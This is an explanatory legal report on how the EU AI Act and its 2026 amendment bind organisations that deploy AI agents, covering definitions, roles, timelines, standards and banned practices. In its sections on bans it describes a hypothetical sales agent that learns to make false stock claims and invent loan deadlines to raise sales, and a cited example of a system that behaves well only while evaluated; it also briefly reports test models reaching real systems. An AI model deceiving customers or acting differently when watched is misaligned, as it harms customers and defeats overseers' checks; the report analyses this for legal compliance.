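# Obligations under the EU AI Act for organisations that deploy AI agents after 2026

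## Who the Act binds and where AI agents fit

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in every member state, to public bodies as well as companies. It follows the approach of European product safety law. It bans a few practices, sets requirements that some systems must meet before they go on sale, and leaves most of the rest alone. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 ("the 2026 amendment"), moved several of the start dates and rewrote some of the duties.

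The Act places the heaviest obligations on companies that develop AI, but it also binds "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems in their work. Most employers and public offices encounter the Act as deployers. They increasingly deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by calling tools and acting on other systems, with little human involvement between steps.

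Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's customer-service agent, a program built around a large language model, receives the message. The model generates a request to the order database, a short piece of structured text that names a function and fills in the customer's number, and the program sends it. The database returns an order for one kettle, which cost €45 and was delivered four days ago. The program passes this to the model together with the shop's refund policy, and the model generates a second request, asking the payment service to refund €45 to the customer's card. Then it writes a reply to the customer. No employee sees any of this, though a sensibly built agent would hand a €4,500 claim to a person.

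*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists refunds and changes to orders among the routine actions of customer-service agents. If a chatbot misreads the refund policy, an employee can still correct its answer, whereas an agent that makes the same mistake has already sent the money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

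The Act has no category for AI agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, before such agents were widely used, and lawmakers finished the text in 2024. The Act regulates AI systems. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers extended it to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks. The language model inside the refund agent is an example of a general-purpose model.

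Legal scholars disagree about how to interpret the Act's lack of a definition for agents. Nannini and colleagues call it a deliberate choice, saying that lawmakers defined AI systems by what they do so as not to need a new definition for each new design. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents upset the Act's assumptions that a system has a clear boundary when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each duty has a clear owner. Both views can be right, because a definition may be wide enough to cover agents while the duties attached to it fit them badly. When lawmakers reopened the Act in 2026, they added definitions of company size, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, and decided to rewrite the definition of "safety component", but they did not add one for agents.

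### The refund agent under Article 3(1)

The analysis therefore starts from the Act's general definition of an AI system, which is reproduced with its other definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, follows the Commission's guidelines in dividing the definition into seven elements. The refund agent meets them as follows.

| Element of the definition | In the refund agent |
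|---|---|
| Machine-based | It is software running on servers. |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | It goes from complaint to refund without an employee approving the steps. An agent that waits for a click before each action would also qualify. |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It changes course when the database returns something unexpected, and it may store notes on earlier cases. |
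| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Its instructions set an explicit one: settle complaints within the refund policy. |
| Inference from input | The model works out from a free-form message which order and which rule are relevant. Nobody wrote a rule for that message. |
| Outputs | The reply is content, and the choice to refund is a decision. |
| Influence on physical or virtual environments | The payment record changes and €45 reaches the customer. |

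Adaptiveness is the weakest fit, since a simple agent may keep no memory from one customer to the next. Such an agent can still be an AI system, because the word "may" in the definition makes adaptiveness optional. Inference is more useful for distinguishing AI systems from other software. A fixed script that refunds every parcel scanned at the returns desk moves money just as the agent does, but it would probably not qualify as an AI system because it applies a rule that a person wrote.

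Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every element. The European Commission reaches nearly the same conclusion, more tentatively, in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act. It says an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and have some form of interface, which turns the model into a system. The definitions of system and model are therefore "sufficient to cover AI agents", and the rules for both apply. The Commission explains that it cannot be more exact than "typically" because people use "agent" for quite different things. It adds that its regulatory considerations are "only preliminary at this stage".

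### Lagodinsky's question

In 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents and whether the Commission planned a strategy for them. He pointed to autonomous operation, interaction between systems, and misuse, according to *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex that September. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered with "preliminary observations". By early November, Lagodinsky had asked for a clearer position. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes his worry that the definition may not capture the actions that agents take autonomously.

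The wording gives his view some support. Article 3(1) lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, all things a person might read and then act on, whereas a refund is itself an act. One could argue that the drafters had in mind software that advises and always leaves a person to act on the advice.

The Act's definition of an AI system appears to cover an agent that issues refunds. The definition gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, and the words "such as" leave the list open. The agent's action begins as an output, because the model generates text naming the payment function and the sum, which ordinary software then carries out. The definition also requires that outputs be able to influence physical or virtual environments, and a refund does this more directly than a recommendation. To put the refund agent outside the Act,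 someone would have to show that the payment request is not an output of the system that produced it, which looks hard for any agent built on a language model that calls tools.

The narrow doubt probably fails. It is harder to dismiss the wider doubt, whether the Act's risk-based rules always reach agents, because an agent can be an AI system and still attract very few duties. The Commission has not committed itself to an answer. According to Bertuzzi (2026), Virkkunen said in April 2026 that the Act covers agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, while the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, was still assessing the new risks. A month later, the law firm ECIJA wrote in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) that the Commission had confirmed agents were fully covered, a firmer claim than the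 one on the Commission's own page. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

### Model, system, deployer

An agent usually involves three parties, each with different obligations under the Act. The model provider develops the general-purpose model. It must publish a summary of the training data, give information to companies that build on the model and, if the model is among the most capable and carries what the Act calls systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The system provider turns the model into a product, here the refund agent, and must ensure that the product meets any applicable requirements before it goes into use. The deployer uses the product under its own authority. It must avoid the banned practices, tell people about AI in certain situations and, if the system is high-risk, follow the provider's instructions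 for use and supervise the system.

Under the Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

Article 3 of the Act lists six kinds of "operator", including importers and distributors. The model provider has rules of its own, and one organisation may hold more than one role. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of how several legal systems handle agents, therefore oversimplifies when it objects that the Act has only two rigid roles, provider and deployer. Its other objection, that the line between those two roles breaks down once an agent consists of many parts, is stronger. Gardhouse and colleagues point out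 that a model provider cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone connects its model to particular tools in a particular workplace, while the deployer knows the workplace but little about the model. In the shop's case, the company that trained the model does not know that the payment service executes refunds instantly, and the shop has no way to see how the model responds to a customer who lies well.

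### Four risk classes, and the purpose that decides between them

A provider's or deployer's duties depend mainly on which of the Commission's four risk classes the system falls into. Some uses are prohibited, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems either form part of certain regulated products or serve a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas such as employment, credit and education. They may go on the market only under strict conditions, which begin to apply to the Annex III uses in December 2027. A third class carries only transparency duties, which have applied since August 2026. The Act sets no specific duties for other systems, though companies may follow voluntary codes.

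The refund agent belongs in the transparency class because it talks to customers. Nannini and colleagues note that the same agent could become high-risk if it fed decisions about credit or insurance. An agent that ranks job applicants is in a high-risk area from the start, even if it has nearly the same software as the shop's agent, with a language model, a few tools and a mailbox. In their account, an agent's legal profile depends on its field, the kind of action it takes and whose rights are at stake. The classes can also overlap. A recruitment agent that chats with candidates has transparency duties as well as the high-risk ones.

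The use that counts under the Act is the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends for it, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The preamble to the 2026 amendment, on EUR-Lex, confirms in its passage on safety components that the provider determines this purpose. If the manual describes an agent as a tool for refunds and the brochure recommends it for sorting job applications, sorting applications is also part of its intended purpose, so a deployer should read both documents.

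*Mind The Gap* treats this reliance on a static purpose as the Act's foundational flaw, arguing that developers cannot foresee the steps an agent will take because it works out its own path to a goal. For the refund agent, this argument is weaker than it seems. The steps vary from one complaint to the next, but the use, settling complaints about orders, stays the same, and the use is what the provider has to state under Article 3. The drafters also took some account of surprises by defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include misuse that results from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems".

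The objection applies to agents that are not built for a particular use. An office assistant with access to mail, files and a browser can both book rooms and rank job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk classification merely by describing its agent as something else. The Commission's non-binding draft classification guidelines of 19 May 2026 suggest that it cannot, because under them a disclaimer alone does not help where the provider's other material shows that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

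### Organisations outside the Union

Article 2, reproduced as amended on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the Act's territorial reach. The Act covers providers that place a system on the EU market or put it into service there, wherever they are based. It covers deployers that are established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union".

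The second rule binds a Dutch shop even if its agent serves only customers in Brazil, because that rule depends on where the deployer is. The third rule covers a Canadian shop when its agent answers a customer in Lyon and refunds her. It also covers an American parent company whose agent in Ohio ranks applicants for the Dublin office, if that office uses the ranking to hire. Server location makes no difference in any of these cases.

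The reach of the third rule is less certain. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) points out that the article covers output used in the Union, while its recital, the explanatory paragraph in the preamble, refers to output "intended to be used" there. If the Canadian shop sells only within Canada and a customer on holiday in Lisbon asks for a refund, the article's wording seems to cover the shop, but the recital's does not. In EU law a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, which favours the stricter reading.

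The Commission has since moved partly towards the opposite view. In its July 2026 guidelines on transparency, it accepts that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a non-EU provider under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. National regulators may still assess each case, and the passage covers only providers and the transparency duties, so a non-EU deployer of a high-risk agent would be unwise to rely on it.

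The Act does not cover some activities, wherever they happen: exclusively military, defence and national security uses, systems made solely for scientific research, and purely personal use. Systems released under free and open-source licences are also exempt unless they are high-risk, involve banned practices or have transparency duties, so a refund agent built from open-source parts does not qualify. Research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service are exempt too, except for testing in real-world conditions. A shop can therefore test its agent on invented orders under this exemption, but not on real complaints.

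That last exemption has become contentious for AI developers. In September 2026, after models being tested at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had got into real systems, a Commission spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place". But Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions, since the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Deployers rarely have this problem because, by definition, they are already using the system.

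### Who is the deployer? Three cases

The simplest case is a shop that licenses a finished agent. The vendor is the provider because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name. The shop is the deployer because it has authority over the agent. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that having "authority" over a system means assuming responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is actually used. The shop does both when it switches the agent on and sets the refund limit. It remains the deployer even if an outside contractor runs the customer desk on its behalf. The vendor's contract also doesn't exempt the shop from the Act's prohibitions. In the Commission's example, an employer that uses a system to infer its workers' emotions is subject to the ban even if the vendor's terms of use exclude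 that use.

In the second case the shop builds the agent itself. It rents access to a language model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its own software send text to the model and receive text back. It writes the instructions, connects the order database and the payment service, and starts the agent under its own name. The AI company is still the provider of the model, but the shop is now both the provider and the deployer of the system. The shop counts as a provider even though it has sold nothing, because "putting into service" under Article 3 includes supply for one's own use. The European Commission gives the example of a public authority that develops a system in-house to predict fraud among recipients of a household allowance. Hiring a software company to write the code changes little, since a provider can also be someone who "has" a system developed.

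Being a provider as well as a deployer adds a modest amount of work for an organisation that uses a refund agent. An organisation that builds its own recruitment agent would also have to meet all the requirements for providers of high-risk systems, with no vendor to supply the documentation.

Many real arrangements lie between these two. Suppose a vendor sells a platform on which the customer types in instructions and picks tools from a menu. A shop that pastes its refund policy into a ready-made product looks like a deployer, and one that designs the whole sequence of tools and checks looks like a developer, but Article 3 does not define "develops" and gives no threshold. (A separate rule can turn the deployer of an existing system into a provider, for example after certain changes to it.)

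The deployer's identity is least clear in the third case. A clerk in the complaints team connects an agent from a personal account to the shop's mailbox and order system. Nobody approved this, and company policy forbids it.

The exclusion for private use does not cover the clerk. The European Commission counts as professional any activity from which a person regularly gains an economic benefit, which includes answering complaints for a salary. Its guidelines also state that employees are not deployers when they act within their employer's procedures and under its control. This clerk did neither, and the guidelines do not address unauthorised use. On a literal reading, the shop never assumed responsibility for the agent, and the clerk is the deployer.

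That result would be odd, because duties designed for organisations would fall on one member of staff, and an employer could improve its legal position by not checking which agents its staff use. The argument for treating the shop as the deployer is that it gave the clerk access to the mailbox and the order system, the refunds leave its account, and the agent does the shop's business with its customers. The definition does not settle the question, and the answer would probably depend heavily on the facts. An employer that discovers the agent and lets it run has in substance decided to deploy it, whereas one that disconnects it the same day can fairly argue that it never did. Until a regulator or court takes a position, employers are safer deciding openly, by listing the agents that staff may connect to company systems and blocking the others.

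## How the start dates were set in 2024 and moved in 2026

When the Act entered into force in August 2024, it gave organisations between six months and three years to prepare, depending on the duty. The bans and the duty on staff knowledge of AI came first, on 2 February 2025. The rules for general-purpose models and the chapter on governance followed on 2 August 2025. Most other duties, including transparency and the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, were to start on 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the high-risk rules were to start on 2 August 2027.

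The start dates for the high-risk rules depended on technical standards, Commission guidance, and national authorities able to apply the rules. None of these existed yet in 2024, and all three came late.

### Why the 2024 timetable failed

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms. For example, a system must be able to keep logs, and people must be able to oversee it. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the engineering detail. They are voluntary, but if a provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, a provider has to work out for itself how to meet the requirements and then defend its approach.

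The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these documents in May 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the deadline was April 2025, and the two bodies missed it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) records that they had warned of "significant delays" as early as September 2024. That decision adapted the request to the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks away, which the two bodies also missed.

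In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who were to finish the six most delayed drafts. The new target was the last quarter of 2026, so even if everything went to plan, the standards would arrive after the Annex III rules had started to apply.

The guidance on which systems are high-risk was late as well. The Act required it by February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until May. Member states were also slow to set up their authorities and the bodies that certify systems.

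### From the proposal to the Official Journal

The Commission submitted its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that, under the proposal, providers and deployers would have to apply the high-risk rules only once standards and other support tools were available.

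Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over Annex I, the list of regulated products, delayed it. Parliament and the Cypriot presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, reached agreement early on 7 May. They then had less than three months to complete the formalities before 2 August, the date originally set for the high-risk rules to apply.

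Published accounts differ on when the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the text. The European Parliament Research timeline gives 29 May. The Official Journal version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, and the Council's *Voting result* (2026) confirms the Council's date. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

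The final text has fixed dates, so a deployer can plan for 2 December 2027 without watching for a Commission announcement. But the rules will start on that day even if the standards are late again. The preamble says only that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time.

Deployers' transparency duties kept their original start date. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The dates that matter to deployers are now as follows.

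| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, and the duty on staff knowledge of AI (which the 2026 amendment softened) |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most of the Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, credit and public benefits |
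| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment postponed the Annex III rules by sixteen months and the product rules by twelve. It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A warehouse that runs a robot with an AI safety component will find the technical rules in that regulation.

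### Was the delay justified?

The Commission argued for waiting because companies could not sensibly prepare for rules whose technical content was missing. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines had to support the Act "before it starts to apply", in remarks quoted by Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards. The European Parliament and Council made a similar argument in the preamble to the amendment. They wrote that delays to standards and national authorities had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and that keeping the August 2026 date would have risked a significant increase in costs. Marilena Raouna, speaking for the Cypriot presidency, said that the deal "ensures legal certainty" and also mentioned Europe's competitiveness, in a statement carried by CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*.

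Parliament's plenary approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. More than a third of the members who took part did not vote in favour, but the vote covered the whole package, so it is unclear how many of them objected to the new dates.

There is a serious case against the delay, based largely on the amendment's own preamble, which promises simplification "without reducing the level of protection". If an agent ranks a job applicant near the bottom in the spring of 2027, the employer would, under the 2024 dates, have had to tell the applicant that it was using an agent and assign a competent person to supervise it. The Act's high-risk rules will not yet require either under the new dates. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but the EU adopted the high-risk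 rules because it considered existing law insufficient.

The lack of standards is also a weaker reason to delay deployers' duties than providers' duties. The preamble describes standards as technical solutions "for providers". An employer does not need a technical standard to tell applicants about an agent or to name the person who supervises it. Lawmakers could have started those duties in 2026 and postponed only the providers' duties. But a deployer supervises a high-risk system with the help of the provider's instructions for use, and in 2026 many of those instructions would have been guesswork. The delay looks well founded for the technical requirements but less so for the duty to inform people.

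### Systems already in use

The delay also has a lasting effect, because Article 111(2) exempts many older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before a cut-off date, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only if the system undergoes "significant changes" in its design from that date on. The 2024 text set this date at 2 August 2026. The amended article refers instead to "the date of application of Chapter III", the chapter on high-risk systems.

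That wording is unclear because different parts of Chapter III start on different days. The sensible reading is that the cut-off is the date the high-risk requirements begin, which is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An Annex III system that first goes on sale between August 2026 and December 2027 would have had to comply under the old text, but now it may never have to unless someone redesigns it or it is intended for public authorities.

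The bans apply to older systems, but it is less clear whether the other general duties do. Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts an older high-risk system from everything in the Act except the bans, so a recruitment agent that chats with candidates would escape even the transparency duties. However, the preamble describes such systems as free from "additional" obligations, which suggests that duties already in force continue. A deployer would be unwise to rely on the literal reading and stop telling candidates about the agent.

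According to the preamble, the exemption applies to a "type and model" of system. If the provider lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model also qualify, as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore buy an agent in 2029 and still fall under the exemption, but it would need evidence from the vendor of when the product first went on the EU market and what has changed since.

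This idea suits lifts and X-ray machines, which are made as identical units. A cloud-based agent has no obvious unit, and its vendor may change it every week.

### An agent bought in 2027 with a new model in 2028

Suppose the online shop from the previous section buys a second agent in June 2027, this time a high-risk one that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Because the agent is in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply to the shop on that date. In March 2028 the vendor replaces the agent's language model with a newer one from another AI company. The screens, tools and purpose stay the same.

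The answer depends on whether the replacement is a significant change in design, a phrase that the Act does not define. Recital 177 of the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The purpose here has not changed, so the question is whether the new model affects compliance. This test is awkward to apply to an old system, which never had to comply with the requirements and has no approved plan of future changes to compare the replacement with.

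The stronger argument seems to be that switching to a wholly different model ends the exemption, because the model does the ranking. A different model may favour different applicants, make different mistakes and respond differently to a supervisor's corrections, so the vendor's earlier tests no longer show much about how the agent behaves. The vendor could argue that it has merely updated a component. AI companies regularly withdraw old models, and the exemption would be worth little to anyone who uses agents if every replacement ended it. A minor update to the same model is more likely to fall below the threshold. Neither the article nor the preamble gives a measure for the wide range of changes in between.

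If the replacement does count, Article 111 gives no further grace period. The vendor would have to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems, and the shop would need trained supervisors, logs and notices to applicants from the day of the switch, possibly before it knows the model has changed. The shop can reduce that risk by requiring the vendor to announce model changes well in advance. If the vendor had made the same change in October 2027, the system would have stayed exempt, because only changes made on or after the cut-off date matter. If the shop itself picks the new model from a menu, it may also take on the provider's duties.

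The deadline would be different for a town council that bought an agent for public authorities on the same day. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system's design does not change, and a significant redesign brings the date forward. Article 111 does not specify whether this deadline applies when a council uses an agent that the vendor markets to all kinds of employers. The council is a public authority, but the vendor may not have intended the product for public authorities in particular, so planning for 2030 is safer.

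### One standard so far

The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026 and had published it by the end of July. It could not give rise to a presumption of conformity until its reference appeared in the Official Journal, which happened on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament Research timeline, last updated on 21 October, describes the other standards as still under development.

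EN 18286 changes rather little for deployers, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything". It sets out how an organisation that provides AI systems should run its internal processes, such as documentation and control over a product's life cycle. A vendor that follows the standard has shown something about those processes, but not that its recruitment agent keeps usable logs or that a supervisor can stop the agent.

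The standards that would help with those questions are not finished. *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a list from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, shows risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as drafts. The risk management draft did not go out to national standards bodies for comment until May 2026. None of the ten topics in the Commission's 2025 request is specific to agents, and the request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the Annex III duties start. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

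The lack of standards affects deployers mostly through their vendors. The requested standards cover providers' duties under the Act, so a deployer could not have followed them to meet its own. But a deployer cannot yet ask for an agent that meets the European standard on logging or human oversight, and has to judge the vendor's own account of these features. An organisation that builds its own high-risk agent is affected directly, because it is the provider. The amendment gives deployers some help by requiring the Commission to write guidelines on their duties under Article 26, but it sets no deadline. Until the standards and guidelines appear, a buyer can ask the vendor to explain in the contract how the agent meets each requirement, and to adopt the relevant standards once they are published.

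## Duties since February 2025: banned uses and staff knowledge of AI

Two duties have applied to every deployer since 2 February 2025, however harmless its agents are. Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI, and Article 4 requires organisations to take steps to build their staff's knowledge of AI. The bans apply regardless of risk class, so using an agent can breach them even if it is not classed as high-risk because it performs only a minor task.

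The 2024 text of the Act contained eight bans. Four have little to do with ordinary business: predicting crimes from a person's profile, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, sorting people by race or belief from biometric data, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The other four cover manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or in education.

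In its help-desk answer on agents, the European Commission calls the bans on manipulation and exploitation "particularly relevant" and says that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. Providers are mainly responsible for design, but in its guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission interprets "use" to include any misuse, foreseeable or not, and expects deployers not to bypass a provider's safety guardrails. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, and the Commission gives this as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

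### A sales agent told to maximise conversions

Suppose the online shop adds a sales agent to its website. The agent chats with visitors, can see their past purchases, and can offer discounts and instalment loans from a partner lender. The shop instructs it to maximise the share of visitors who buy something. The agent tries out different messages and reuses those that sell best. Within a month, it is telling most visitors that the item on their screen is the last one in stock, although the warehouse holds four hundred.

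A practice breaches the manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) only if four conditions hold at once and there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The first condition is that someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it. The shop meets this condition because it uses an AI system.

The second condition is that the system must use subliminal techniques, which work outside conscious awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The false stock claim fits the European Commission's description of deception, which is false or misleading information that aims to deceive people and influence what they do, or has that effect. A single wrong stock figure probably would not count. The Commission accepts that generative AI sometimes makes things up, and such errors may fall outside the ban if the provider has warned users and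 built in safeguards. The shop can't use that excuse, since its program repeats the false claim because the claim increases sales. The Commission gives almost the same example, a system that learns to deceive because deception improves its performance at its task.

Third, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently than they otherwise would have. A fair example is a visitor who meant to compare prices overnight but bought at once because of the stock claim, though this would be hard to prove for any one visitor. The Commission suggests borrowing from EU consumer law, under which a practice only has to be likely to affect the average consumer's decision. The wording of Article 5 only partly supports this, because it applies "reasonably likely" to the harm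 and not to the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, points out in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, its analysis of the guidelines, that the average consumer may also be a poor standard when a system personalises its messages.

The kettle sale does not meet the fourth condition, significant harm. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as severity, scale, reversibility and the vulnerability of those affected. A customer who spends €45 one week earlier than planned, and who can return the kettle, has hardly suffered significant harm. Ten thousand such customers probably wouldn't change this, because the Future of Privacy Forum reads the condition as always requiring a significant effect on individuals.

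Now suppose the agent invents a deadline, telling a visitor who is already in debt that a €3,000 loan for a new kitchen is available only for the next ten minutes. The visitor signs, and the repayments take most of their income after rent. The technique has hardly changed, but here all four conditions appear to be met.

The ban therefore has a high threshold, and a practice that falls just short of it may still break other laws. The false stock claim for the kettle may well breach EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading practices that can change a purchase decision, even if they cause no significant harm. Both laws allow an agent to persuade honestly, including by appealing to a customer's emotions, as long as it is open about what it is doing and its information is accurate.

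### Whether the shop must have intended it

It is a weak defence that the shop never told its agent to lie, because Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, lawmakers added the effect during the negotiations so that the ban would also cover systems that were not meant to change behaviour. The European Commission concludes that the ban can apply even when no human intended the system to manipulate anyone.

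The obvious objection is that a "purposefully" manipulative technique presumably requires someone to intend the manipulation, and an instruction to maximise conversions is not an instruction to manipulate. The Commission considers it enough that the technique is designed to undermine people's free choice or "objectively" aims to. This stretches the word "purposefully" and is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly. The issue may not matter for the sales agent, because the Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category to which "purposefully" does not apply. But the sentence could also be read as applying "purposefully" to deceptive techniques, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule on it.

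Taking steps to prevent harm is a better defence than lack of intent. The Commission does not regard incidental manipulation as purposeful if the provider has taken appropriate measures against significant harm. The Forum's list of suitable measures is addressed to deployers too. The shop could have the program check every claim about stock or deadlines against the database before sending it. It could also judge the agent by returns and complaints as well as sales. A notice that visitors are chatting with AI reduces the risk of deception, but it doesn't excuse a false claim.

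Tests before launch can miss deceptive behaviour. One of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is a system that detects when it is being evaluated, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then resumes its previous behaviour. A deployer that reads real conversations every week is more likely to notice this.

### Customers who are easier to exploit

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even without deception, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum reports two examples from the guidelines that resemble a sales agent. One is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. The other is a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with cognitive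 disabilities towards expensive medical products.

The shop's agent could start doing this without making any false statements. Suppose visitors who ask about late payment accept the most expensive loans more often, and the agent learns to offer them those loans first, though the shop gave it no instruction about poor customers. As with manipulation, the effect is enough even without intent, so the shop's legal risk depends mainly on whether the offers distort these customers' decisions and how badly the loans hurt them. The shop can check for this pattern by comparing which customers receive and accept the worst offers.

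The list of vulnerabilities is closed and does not include grief or loneliness, although the manipulation ban may cover an agent that exploits them. The guidelines often treat a risk of harm to children as unacceptable even when the same risk might be acceptable for adults.

### When an agent's notes become a social score

Many agents keep notes on the people they deal with. Under Article 5(1)(c), a deployer may not use AI to evaluate or classify people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment. The ban applies when the treatment is unjustified, is out of proportion to the behaviour, or occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. It covers companies as well as public bodies.

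Suppose the refund agent records that a customer has reported eleven broken kettles in a year, and passes the twelfth claim to an employee. This looks harmless, since the data and the treatment belong to the same context and an employee's review is a mild consequence. It would be different if the agent also searched customers' social media posts, labelled some of them quarrelsome and refused their refunds. An agent with memory, web search and the power to refuse refunds could do this even if the shop never designed a scoring system, so a deployer should decide what its agents may store about people and which later decisions may use that information.

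Public bodies run a similar risk with fraud checks. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives the example of a welfare agency that uses AI to estimate the probability of fraud by household allowance recipients, based on unrelated data such as ethnic origin. Credit scoring, by contrast, is normally high-risk rather than banned.

### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Bundesnetzagentur mentions call centres that use webcams and voice recognition to track their employees' anger, and systems that monitor students' attention. The ban does not cover detecting tiredness, because tiredness is a physical state, not an emotion.

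An employer can breach this ban with an assistant it bought for another purpose. If a team leader gives an office agent a meeting recording and asks who sounded annoyed, the agent infers emotions from voices at work. The European Commission applies the ban to general-purpose systems used in this way. The ban addresses the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students, so it probably does not cover a tool that rates only customers' anger on calls. But most permitted emotion recognition is high-risk and comes with a separate duty to notify people. A recorded call also contains the employee's voice, so analysing the whole call could still breach the ban.

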